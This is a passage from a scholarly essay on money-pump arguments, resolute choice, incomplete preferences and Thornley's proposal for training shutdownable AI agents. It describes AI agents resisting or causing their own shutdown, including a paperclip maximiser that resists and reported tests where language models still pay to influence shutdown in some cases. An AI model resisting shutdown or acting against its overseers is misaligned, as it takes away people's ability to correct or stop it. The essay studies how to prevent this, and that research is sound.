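For an expected-utility maximiser, V is a weighted sum and the Z term cancels, so past risks make no difference. For any other agent, this rule makes the later preference agree with the earlier one. Machina's ticket holder therefore wants to keep the ticket when the time comes, while McClennen's keeps it despite preferring to sell. They behave identically, but this difference in preference matters for the objections below.

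Some past risks seem to matter. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, describe an impartial person with one prize to give. She can give it to R, or she can toss a coin between B and G, which would leave the winner slightly worse off. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances. Once the coin has landed, she could avoid that loss by giving the prize to R instead. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that B and G each benefited from having a real chance, and that going back on the toss would destroy this benefit.

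The same reasoning answers a puzzle that Machina discussed. If a coin toss was better than simply choosing someone, why not toss again after the coin lands heads and B wins? Tossing again would mean that G had a three-quarters chance overall and B only a quarter.

Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to every violation of expected utility theory. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. An agent that dislikes unknown odds prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, since red has a known chance of one third. If it then learns that the ball is not green, the chance of red could be anything from one third to one. Bradley and Stefánsson find it hard to justify keeping to the original plan for the original reason, because that would mean ignoring what the agent has learned.

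The ticket holder's case is closer to the urn than to the prize, since it gave nobody a chance that selling would take away. Another problem is deciding how far back to look. If a second agent with the same ranking of prospects buys a surviving ticket after the first draw, then under Machina's rule the first agent refuses 3,000 and the second accepts it, though their tickets are identical. If the second agent survived a different lottery last week, it is unclear whether that risk counts too. Without a limit on which past risks count, the right choice depends on where someone starts the decision tree.

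### Computing a plan to keep

An agent willing to follow the best plan still has to find it. The usual method is dynamic programming, which starts at the last choice points, keeps only the best option at each, and works backward. It relies on Bellman's principle, that every later part of a best plan is the best plan for what remains. The principle holds if the agent satisfies both dynamic consistency and separability. On the ticket tree, dynamic programming fails at the first step because selling beats holding at the last choice point, so the method discards holding before comparing plans that include it with other whole plans.

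Jaffray's own example uses a fair coin and the urn, with yellow in place of green. The prize is 100. The agent can commit now to betting on black if the coin lands heads and yellow if it lands tails, with a bonus of 1. Or it can wait until the coin lands and then choose between a bet on red and a bet on the colour the coin selected, which comes with a bonus of 2.

Reasoning backward, an agent that strongly dislikes unknown odds sees that after the toss it would bet on red and give up the bonus. Waiting therefore gives it a one-third chance of 100. Committing now gives the same chance, because the coin evens out the unknown mix of black and yellow. It also adds 1, so the agent commits. But if it had waited and bet on the coin's colour, it would have won in the same cases and received 1 more every time.

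The obvious remedy, listing every plan and picking the best, quickly becomes impractical because twenty yes-or-no choices on separate branches already make more than a million plans. Jaffray instead uses a two-stage procedure to look for a plan that is undominated, meaning that no other plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some case.

1. Pick several sets of positive weights for the possible events, and treat each set as if it were the agent's probabilities. For each set, use ordinary dynamic programming to find the plan with the highest weighted gain. No other plan can dominate this one, since a dominating plan would have a higher weighted gain.
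2. Work backward through the smaller tree that these plans make up. At each choice point, use the agent's real preferences to choose, but only among continuations that belong together in one of the plans from the first stage.

The second stage needs its restriction because moves from two undominated plans can combine into a dominated one. Jaffray shows this with a weaker arrangement he calls justifiable choice, in which each self promises only to choose moves that each belong to some undominated plan. Such an agent never pays to return to an earlier position or to avoid information, but it can end up with a dominated plan.

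The ticket game shows another weakness of that arrangement. Holding and selling are both undominated, so the promise rules out only the seal. A holder that promises only this will decline the seal and then sell, which saves it the 10 but leaves it with the prospect it ranked last.

Jaffray also considers selves with limited patience. Each self accepts a plan if, by its own standards, the plan is worse than its best alternative by no more than a fixed amount. This makes resolve a matter of degree. The procedure can fail altogether if the selves reject every plan.

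### Choosing as if before learning anything

Some researchers who study the theory of artificial agents reject separability for a different reason. An updateless agent chooses a policy as if it had not yet observed anything, then does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it makes. It does not need to have committed to the policy beforehand. If it faces a situation it never considered in advance, it works out what it would have chosen for that situation and does that.

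The standard example uses a reliable predictor and a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $499,975 on average. After tails, paying just loses $50. An agent that considers only the outcomes it can still reach will refuse, while an updateless agent will pay.

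*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical response to Gustafsson's book, concludes from such cases that separability is false and that the book's whole chain of arguments therefore fails. That conclusion is too strong. Paying is worthwhile in these cases because the predictor's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. The ticket game has no predictor, and nothing that happens after a failed first draw depends on what the holder would have done with a surviving ticket. A defender of separability could make an exception for predictors and keep the principle for ordinary decision trees.

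Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, makes a broader objection in a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length. He says that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once it observes that it is not in them. He also gives an example without a predictor. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston, and since Bob's preference is stronger, they would choose Boston if those were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, where he would be very happy and Alice would be no happier than in Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the offer and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because this plan already favours Bob in most cases.

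A couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers an 80% chance of California with Atlanta as the fallback to the same chance with Boston as the fallback. These preferences violate independence. Suppose California falls through and someone offers to move them to Boston instead of Atlanta for a penny. The money pump works only if they accept, but they refuse because they still take into account that they might have ended up in California.

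The example shows that violating independence need not lead to a loss, but the couple would still pay the penny if they considered only what was left after the bad news. Fairness gives them a reason to consider more than that, though Bob has to accept that a chance of California was worth something to him even though it didn't work out. Bradley and Stefánsson's account of chances would support that view. It is harder to see what would give a single agent with a ticket a similar reason.

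An agent can choose updatelessly without violating independence. Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory maximised expected utility, though he described this as a placeholder. So updatelessness weakens one argument for independence but gives no reason to violate it. Updatelessness may still matter for self-modifying AI. By Omohundro's reasoning, a system that can rewrite itself would remove foreseeable losses, and before the coin toss, a policy of refusing to pay the $50 is such a loss.

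### Gustafsson's objections

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson finds resolute choice plausible only until someone explains how it works. He distinguishes six explanations and rejects each as an answer to money pumps. The table applies them to a ticket holder that has just heard the offer of 3,000.

| Version | Why the agent holds the ticket | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | It follows the plan although it prefers to sell | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
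| Revision | Adopting the plan changed its preferences | It escapes only by dropping the preferences under attack |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan left it unable to sell | Agents can still depart from plans they have adopted |
| Second-order | It has a further preference for being steadfast | That preference belongs with its ordinary ones, to which the axioms apply |
| Fine-grained | It counts holding as planned and selling against the plan as different outcomes | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it now |
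| Conservative | It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to depart | It does prefer to depart, so this version gives it no help |

The conservative version matters mainly for agents with preferential gaps, which often have no preference for departing.

Gustafsson also objects to revision and constraint on the grounds that a power to change or bind oneself is an extra option, which the original tree did not contain. If the option is added, an exploiter can attach a cost to it. The seal in the ticket game is already such an option.

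Gustafsson also considers a defence of the counter-preferential version. The agent might say that keeping to the plan serves its ends, because holding the ticket is better than what it would have had without the plan, a sealed ticket less 10. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason at the start, but once the ticket has survived, the agent can no longer choose the seal. Its alternative to holding is then 3,000, which it prefers.

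*On Money-Pump Arguments* replies that these objections assume the separability they are meant to defend. This is a fair criticism of some of them. When Gustafsson says that the reasons for adopting a plan no longer apply, or that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, he assumes that only what lies ahead matters, which Machina denies. But the objections to revision and constraint do not depend on separability, so they would hold even if past risks mattered.

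*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent's attitude to a risky prospect is part of what it ultimately wants, and doesn't only reflect how well the prospect serves its other ends, critics cannot show that the resulting series of choices is irrational. This supports Machina's position more than McClennen's. A ticket holder that cares about its whole exposure to risk is getting what it wants when it refuses the cash.

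Thornley rejects using coherence arguments to forecast AI behaviour, but he sides with Gustafsson here. Commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, he argued that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them, and that changing them does nothing to defend the original ones. The essay's author replied with the example of an investor who aims to maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This investor has the same preference about the whole course of their wealth at every point, so they neither act against it nor change it.

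Another commenter pointed out that expected-utility maximisers also stick to their plans. To show that the investor differs from them, the author would need a choice point where a fresh evaluation favours leaving the plan but the investor stays with it. The author's reply to the dilemma doesn't include one. The ticket game has such a choice point, but there the resolute holder must face the dilemma, unless Machina is right about the holder's preferences.

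### A rule against completing the loss

An agent can stop the payments by following a standing rule never to accept a trade that completes a losing series. But this rule can leave the agent worse off, by its own ranking, than paying would have.

In the permit office's simple pump, a myopic robot with the rule accepts the first two trades, A for C and C for B, and refuses the third. It has paid nothing, but it started with A and now holds B, and it prefers A to B. A robot with the rule that looks ahead would foresee that it would end up with B, so it would refuse the first trade and keep A. Without the rule, this robot would have traded once and stopped at C, which it prefers to A.

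Under the rule, the robot does not pay the opening fee in the Upfront Money Pump and ends up with B, although it would have preferred to pay the fee and get A. The ticket holder does no better, because the rule excludes the seal and the holder goes on to sell, as it did under Jaffray's justifiable choice.

Under a stricter rule that forbids all trades, the robot would keep A and the holder would keep its ticket. But the robot would also refuse a single swap of A for C with no further offers to follow. An agent that chooses whole plans avoids this because its plan specifies which offers to refuse in each decision tree, so the agent must know which tree it is in.

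The milder rule requires the agent to remember earlier trades and, Gustafsson would add, to care about what it can no longer change. These drawbacks need not matter to an agent that rarely faces a money pump. Such an agent may lose less by keeping a crude rule, or even by occasionally paying, than by giving up preferences it cares about.

### A policy fixed before deployment

When developers fix an agent's policy before they deploy it, the agent can look resolute when it refuses the 3,000. Whether it is resolute depends first on what the policy takes as input.

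If a policy depends only on the present state, the first draw cannot affect its choice, so a policy that refuses the cash after that draw would also refuse it in the same choice with no earlier draw. It has no contrary preference to overcome, and its choices are consistent with preferring the gamble. An observer would call it resolute only by assuming that it shares the ticket holder's preferences.

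A policy that also takes the history as input can make the same choices as the resolute holder, taking 3,000 in a fresh choice and refusing it after surviving the first draw. Those choices don't show whether it resembles McClennen's agent, which would rather sell, or Machina's, which would rather hold. It may resemble neither, because a resolute chooser compares plans and adopts one, whereas here all the comparing may have happened during training. The agent may have no ranking of prospects apart from its responses.

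Gustafsson's main objection to resolute choice barely applies to an agent like that. He takes a preference to be a disposition to rank prospects mentally when comparing them, and an agent that doesn't rank prospects this way has no preference to act against. So even if resolute choice is irrational in people, as he argues, it doesn't follow that a trained policy will take the cash.

An experimenter can check whether the agent's choice depends on the plan or only on the options by offering it the 3,000 twice, once with the first draw in its history and once without. If the agent refuses only when the draw is in its history, it is following a whole plan in the sense that matters for predicting its behaviour. If it refuses both times, its consistency is not evidence that it is sticking to a plan.

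## The case that incomplete preferences are safe from exploitation

The resolute ticket holder must either act against a preference it would have in a fresh choice or change that preference. An agent with a preferential gap can keep to a plan more easily because, where it has no preference, it doesn't have to act against one. Thornley and others argue from this that AI agents could have incomplete preferences and still avoid every loss they can foresee, and that the incompleteness could make them easier to shut down.

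*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) gives an example of a gap in preferences. On Monday a customer picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. On Tuesday the customer picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday the pistachio has run out, and the customer chooses mint with chips over plain mint without hesitation. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. The gap has limits, since the customer would prefer pistachio to mint with raisins.

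### Permitted to lose but not compelled

The agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg (A) against a wedding album (B) still prefers the egg to the egg less one dollar (A−). It has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. It holds A and knows that it can swap A for B and, if it does, can then swap B for A−. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997. It is a single-souring pump, since one of the options comes back slightly worse.

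The agent can accept or refuse either swap without acting against any of its preferences. If it accepts both, it has paid a dollar for an egg it already owned. An agent that tossed a fair coin at each offer would keep A half the time, end with B a quarter of the time, and end with A− a quarter of the time. But its preferences don't require it to pay, whereas the delivery robot's preferences do in the Upfront Money Pump.

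A defender of completeness can reply that preferences are defective if they permit such a loss. That may be a fair criticism of the preferences, but it is a weak basis for predicting what an agent will do, since the agent can avoid the loss with any habit that steers it away from the second swap. Completeness is therefore the least well-supported axiom in the case for coherence, and parts of Gustafsson's case for the other axioms depend on it.

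Thornley's 2023 essay proposes such a habit. The agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. In the egg game, an agent that has given up A may keep B but may not take A−. The rule blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance, and can reason backward.

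Suppose the rule forced the agent to act against a preference. The agent has passed up A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C even though it prefers B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. Everything the agent could reach by passing up A was therefore worse than A, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

The rule is a conservative form of resolute choice and violates Decision-Tree Separability, so Gustafsson would consider it irrational. Thornley replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an agent, who only needs the behaviour to be possible.

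A trained policy whose only input is the present offer responds the same way whether the agent gave up A for B or has always held B. To be sure of not ending up with A− after giving up A, it would have to refuse A− in both cases, and its behaviour would then no longer show a preferential gap between B and A−.

### Whether a theorem supplies completeness

Writers on AI safety had often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. In the same essay, Thornley examined the theorems these writers cited and found that none of them had this conclusion.

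Savage's theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, does not mention dominated strategies. Cox's theorem concerns only degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. It implies that a policy for responding to observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley finds a similar problem in Omohundro's derivation, which assumes that any transitive ranking ranks every pair of options.

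One commenter answered that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small coherence theorem to make the point. Suppose an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and would never pay a positive total for a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. The commenter pointed out that this set-up assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every move has no gaps in its preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cyclic preferences.

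The commenter also thought Thornley was reading informal summaries too strictly, because they rarely list every condition of a theorem. In the end, the two disagreed about whether the literature contained a serious mistake, but they agreed about the mathematics and agreed that a case for AI risk cannot rest on these theorems alone. So avoiding dominated strategies leads to expected-utility maximisation only if the agent's preferences are complete for some other reason.

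### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has argued on both sides of this question. In *Why Subagents?* (2019) he described an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, pepperoni or mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. He saw no way to exploit this. He suggested modelling such an agent as a set of subagents, each of which maximises its own utility and can veto a trade.

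In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that this was wrong, because the subagents would do better to bargain away some of their vetoes. In their example, John's utilities are 3 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 1 for anchovy. David's are 3 for anchovy, 2 for pepperoni and 1 for mushroom. If they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and then anchovy for pepperoni, John vetoes the first swap. They lose nothing, but they keep mushroom when both would rather have pepperoni.

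Suppose that a third of the time they will hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and two thirds of the time they will hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. The table shows what happens if they agree beforehand to give up their vetoes.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 2.33 |
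| Both give them up | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| John gives his up, David does so with probability 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

David gains nothing if both give up their vetoes outright, but both gain from the randomised agreement. It leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a deal is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. An agent with such preferences would therefore have a reason to commit itself to these deals, and would keep doing so until a utility function could represent its preferences. They present the argument as a sketch, and it assumes, among other things, that the subagents agree about which offers are likely.

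*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* points out that a system need not have a utility function just because nobody can drain it of resources. To conclude that it has one, we must also assume, as John and David do, that the system does not pass up certain gains.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley attributed the missed gain to the veto rule. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent avoids any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of its utility functions and better by at least one. It chooses freely among the rest. An agent that foresees the chance to get pepperoni would never stay with mushroom, so the contract would not improve its outcome. A short-sighted agent might miss the pepperoni, but it would not know that it had, and so would have no reason to change its preferences.

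Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley responded by treating the unknown offers as chance events. If the pepperoni offer comes with probability 0.5 and the agent would accept it with probability p, then swapping mushroom for anchovy amounts to a lottery with a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare that lottery with mushroom, and whichever it picks, it has not knowingly taken something worse.

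I think this is a good answer for an agent that decides for itself whether to complete its preferences, but it is less reassuring for an agent whose preferences come from training. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a far-sighted designer, or the training process, could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley concedes that training may make this hard to avoid.

He adds that completing the preferences helps only if some offers are more common than others. Suppose that half the time choosing A means missing an improved A, and half the time choosing B means missing an improved B. An agent that chooses A with probability p misses the improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. But few training environments are likely to be so evenly balanced.

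### Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replaced these informal rules with a precise one and proved what it achieves. He requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. This condition is weaker than transitivity, but it rules out the delivery robot's preferences. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, works as follows at each choice point.

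1. List the plans that are still available.
2. Discard any plan that is worse than another on the list, then any plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one, and so on until no more drop out.
3. Among the plans that remain, discard any that an alternative strictly beat when the agent considered them earlier.
4. Choose any plan that is left.

The second step, a rule called Strong Maximality, comes from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Petersen added the third step, which only narrows down options that are already acceptable, so it never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

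In the egg game, the agent starts with three plans, which end in A, B and A−. It discards the plan that ends in A− because A is better, and it may follow either of the other two. If it swaps A for B and is then offered A−, the second step removes nothing, because the agent cannot rank B against A−. The third step removes A−, so the agent keeps B, the album.

Petersen distinguishes agents whose preferences can compel them to take a sure loss from agents whose preferences merely permit one. His results depend on how the agent handles later choices:

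- A myopic agent that uses Strong Maximality alone can never be compelled to take a sure loss in a tree without chance events. It may still stumble into one.
- A naive agent that uses the full rule never ends up with a plan that another available plan strictly beats. This also holds with chance events, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- A sophisticated agent that uses the full rule gets the same protection even when probabilities do depend on its later plans, as they do when someone predicts its choices. Strong Maximality alone is not enough here.
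- A resolute agent is protected simply because it carries out a plan that was acceptable at the start.

These results answer the money pump for completeness in a wide range of decision trees of any size, but they do not cover every agent that violates the axioms. When a tree includes chance events, Petersen represents the agent by a set of utility functions, each of which weights outcomes by their probabilities. The ticket holder violates independence, so no such set describes it.

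### Whether the gaps survive repeated use

The rule protects the agent by restricting its choices, but these restrictions might accumulate. After enough choices, an agent with preferential gaps might act just like one with complete preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling. This matters to anyone who wants the gaps for their effect on behaviour, because that effect would disappear.

Petersen's first answer is that what an agent chooses differs from what it was permitted to choose. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, placed in different directions. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable. But this doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, since it could just as well have set off towards the water. If the agent knows the whole decision tree, on Petersen's account the rule never reduces the set of plans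 that were acceptable at the start.

Wentworth replied to Petersen that the result is of little use. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan at the beginning and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If the plan ends with the agent's shutdown button unpressed, the agent might actively stop people from pressing the button. Petersen agreed that his rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds conditions for that purpose.

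Another commenter gave an example in which the rule itself requires the agent to cross a gap. The agent chooses between A and B, and if it takes B, it can later swap it for A+, an improved A. The rule allows it to end with A+ or B but not A, so it must first choose B. If the button is unpressed in A and A+ but pressed in B, the agent has a reason to influence the button in order to reach A+. Petersen replied, correctly, that the agent can still end with either A+ or B, but the commenter was worried that the agent had to choose B first.

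Petersen does find trammelling when the agent is unaware of part of the tree. Suppose the agent thinks it is making a single choice between the egg (A) and the album (B), and takes the album. It then unexpectedly gets the chance to swap the album for A−. Because it knows it could have had A, an extended version of the rule requires it to refuse the swap, although it has no preference between B and A−.

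He proves two limits on this effect for trees without chance events. First, there is no trammelling if the newly discovered parts of the tree contain no new outcomes. Second, suppose they do contain new outcomes, and that the outcomes divide into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes within a class but none across classes. The agent then always chooses freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. Roughly, it remains free to choose between the best outcomes in each class.

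The second limit does not cover ordinary gaps. The collector cannot compare the egg with the album, but can compare the egg with the egg plus a million dollars, and can probably compare the egg plus a million dollars with the album. So the outcomes do not divide into separate classes. They would do so only if the agent had gaps that no improvement could close, however large, and very few people have gaps like that. Thornley's proposal for AI agents would create such gaps deliberately.

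### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when asked, doesn't try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Two theorems suggest that this is hard for agents with complete preferences. If such an agent is indifferent between shutting down early and shutting down late, any small improvement to the late option gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any small improvement to the early option gives it a reason to cause shutdown.

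Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent may have almost any preferences among ten-step lives and among twenty-step lives, but it has no preference between any ten-step life and any twenty-step life. He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

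Thornley answers the worry that an agent that chooses at random might resist shutdown half the time by noting that a competent agent is hardly ever certain how long it will last. Whether it resists shutdown or allows it, the agent has some chance of lasting any given length of time, and only the probabilities differ. His proof then takes three steps.

1. He assumes that the agent also lacks preferences between lotteries whose possible lengths do not overlap. He derives this from the original condition and a few others that he expects competent agents to meet.
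2. He assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not pay to make some of them more likely than others. Someone who would be equally happy with any flavour on a prize wheel has no reason to bribe the person spinning it. It follows that the agent never pays to change how likely it is to live for one length of time or another. Thornley calls this property Neutrality.
3. He assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another that is available. It follows that the agent never resists shutdown where resisting is costly, meaning that some way of allowing shutdown would be at least as good for every possible length and better for at least one.

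In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about paperclips and will shut down after one or two steps. If it resists shutdown, it gives up a paperclip in the first step but is much more likely to run for two steps.

| Option | Chance of only one step | Paperclips in a one-step life | Paperclips in a two-step life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

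An agent that maximised the average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at either length, so it always allows shutdown. This is close to what Wentworth said he wanted, an agent that won't spend resources to get its shutdown button pressed or unpressed.

Thornley thinks that resisting shutdown would almost always use up resources the agent could have put toward its goals. He discusses some exceptions. The agent might happen to build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. It might also treat surviving after resistance as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make more paperclips in that case. He argues that such agents would resist only by accident, or would put very little effort into it.

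Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent ranks options by adding up the expected utility it would get at each possible length of its life, ignoring how likely each length is. This settles the choices that Neutrality leaves open, so he remarks that the agent's preferences are complete in deployment. But this does not make the agent coherent. Suppose it values coins and must choose between two lotteries that pay only if its life is short. Lottery X pays 10 coins and gives a 0.1 chance of a short life, while Y pays 9 coins and gives a 0.9 chance. The agent prefers X because it ignores those chances.

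Now mix each lottery half and half with a third, which never gives coins and gives the agent an even chance of a short life. If the agent's life is short, it can expect about 1.7 coins from the mixture with X and about 5.8 from the mixture with Y. It therefore prefers the mixture with Y, which violates independence. Thornley's proof avoids this problem because it assumes independence only for lotteries that agree on the probability of each length of life.

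### Training the gaps into agents

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not favour choosing at random. When an agent can always tell what state it is in, some policy that takes a fixed action in each state earns at least as much reward as any other policy. An agent that learned such a policy would have complete preferences by Thornley's behavioural definition.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, changed the reward to favor random choice. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins, and can step on a button that delays the end of the game. Each agent plays a series of these short games. If it keeps choosing the same game length, its reward shrinks. It cannot observe or remember the lengths it chose before, so it cannot alternate between them. The best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins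 as possible in the time available.

They score the agents on two measures, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out as

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l)

where P(l) is the probability that the agent chooses length l. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a Neutrality of 1, and one that chooses the same length nine times in ten scores about 0.47. Usefulness is 1 if the agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has. Thornley and colleagues found that their simple agents learned to do well on both. They had used a limited tabular method, which learns about each state separately and so reveals little about how the behaviour carries over to new situations.

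*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests this with neural networks and language models. The researchers trained gridworld agents on a new kind of reward, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen. These agents scored higher on Usefulness than agents trained on a more conventional reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. A language model trained on the new kind of reward reached the maximum Usefulness and nearly the maximum Neutrality.

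A harder test asked whether language models would pay to influence when they were shut down, which they had not met in training. A neutral agent would never do so. Cullen and colleagues report these results for models from the Qwen and Llama families:

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
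| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The training clearly changed what the models did in an unfamiliar setting. But Thornley's proof requires an agent to refuse every such payment, and these models still paid in about a quarter of cases. They may have learned to choose at random more generally, even where the theory requires them to refuse. If so, developers may have to train models directly to refuse, though Thornley expects competent agents to learn this by default. In another version of the work, the team also trained Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b.

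### The cost of not caring how long one lasts

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful in the ordinary sense. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which extends it to five. If the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one, an ordinary agent presses the button and gets two, while a neutral agent randomises and averages 1.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because the measure compares an agent only with others given the same amount of time. The loss grows without limit as the longer game offers more coins. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

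He compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley anticipates this kind of comparison. The reasoning is bad for the tax dodger because they prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. Thornley's agent has no such preference between a short life and a long one, so it is not irrational by its own standards, though its owner may still prefer the longer game.

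Neutral agents can make long-term investments. Thornley compares an action that earns $1 immediately with one that earns nothing at first and $3 in the next step if the agent is still running. Adding the utilities for the two possible run lengths gives 2 for the first action and 3 for the second, so the agent invests. But with the same utilities, it would invest even if it had a 99% chance of being shut down before the $3 arrived. Designers can adjust the weight on each length, but they would have to choose weights that suit the risks the agent will face.

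Thorstad also doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the drawbacks of Thornley's proposal. When a person asks an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that something may be going wrong, so an agent that cares at all about human preferences may come to prefer shutting down. This is reasonable for an agent that does care, but Thornley designed his proposal for agents whose goals have turned out badly, like the one that wants only paperclips.

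Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use incomplete preferences for a different purpose, which is to have AI systems recognise that people sometimes cannot rank two options. People who have to choose anyway may choose differently on different occasions, and a system that assumes complete preferences will mistake this for irrationality. For shutdown, they give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh disobeying it. This violates the continuity axiom, and they acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

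## The case that exploitability predicts little about AI behaviour

An agent that gives a shutdown instruction absolute priority over its task violates continuity, and nobody has found a money pump that works against it. For the philosopher Adam Bales, this is one of three places where the argument from exploitation to expected-utility maximisation breaks down. Harris, who summarised Bales's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, sets out the claims that the argument needs:

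- Exploitability: an agent that avoids exploitation must satisfy all four axioms.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will avoid exploitation.
- Informativeness: knowing that an AI maximises expected utility allows us to predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. He is interested in prediction, so he asks only whether an AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, whatever it calculates internally.

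### A penny to avoid an ever smaller risk

The agent described earlier prefers two candy bars to one and one to sudden death, but accepts no risk of death for the second bar. Suppose it holds a lottery with a 90% chance of two bars and a 10% chance of death. It prefers one bar to this lottery. If it also prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, it will pay a penny to have two bars for certain.

That seems sensible. But the agent pays the same penny when the risk of death is 1%, or one in a million, or one in a trillion trillion. An expected-utility maximiser facing a risk q pays only if

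q × (u(two bars) − u(death)) > u(two bars) − u(two bars less a penny).

If the gap on the left is a billion times the gap on the right, it stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to one in a billion. No finite gap would make it worthwhile at every risk, however small.

Bales calls the first agent quasi-exploitable. It hasn't fallen for a money pump, because paying the penny would have saved its life if the lottery had come out badly. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson accepts that this is only almost a money pump, but he still thinks it reveals irrational preferences, since an exploiter can collect a fixed sum with almost no chance of having to give anything up. One could defend the agent by saying that death is infinitely worse than losing a candy bar. Gustafsson answers a parallel defence, that some prizes are infinitely good, by arguing that such an agent should then pay any finite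 sum for the tiniest improvement in its chances, which he finds fanatical.

Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid this pattern. A system designed to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It could then treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and accept any finite loss to make it less likely. This wouldn't make the system easy to rob. If a stranger promises infinite value in return for £100, there are probably better ways to pursue infinite value with the money than giving it to a possible liar.

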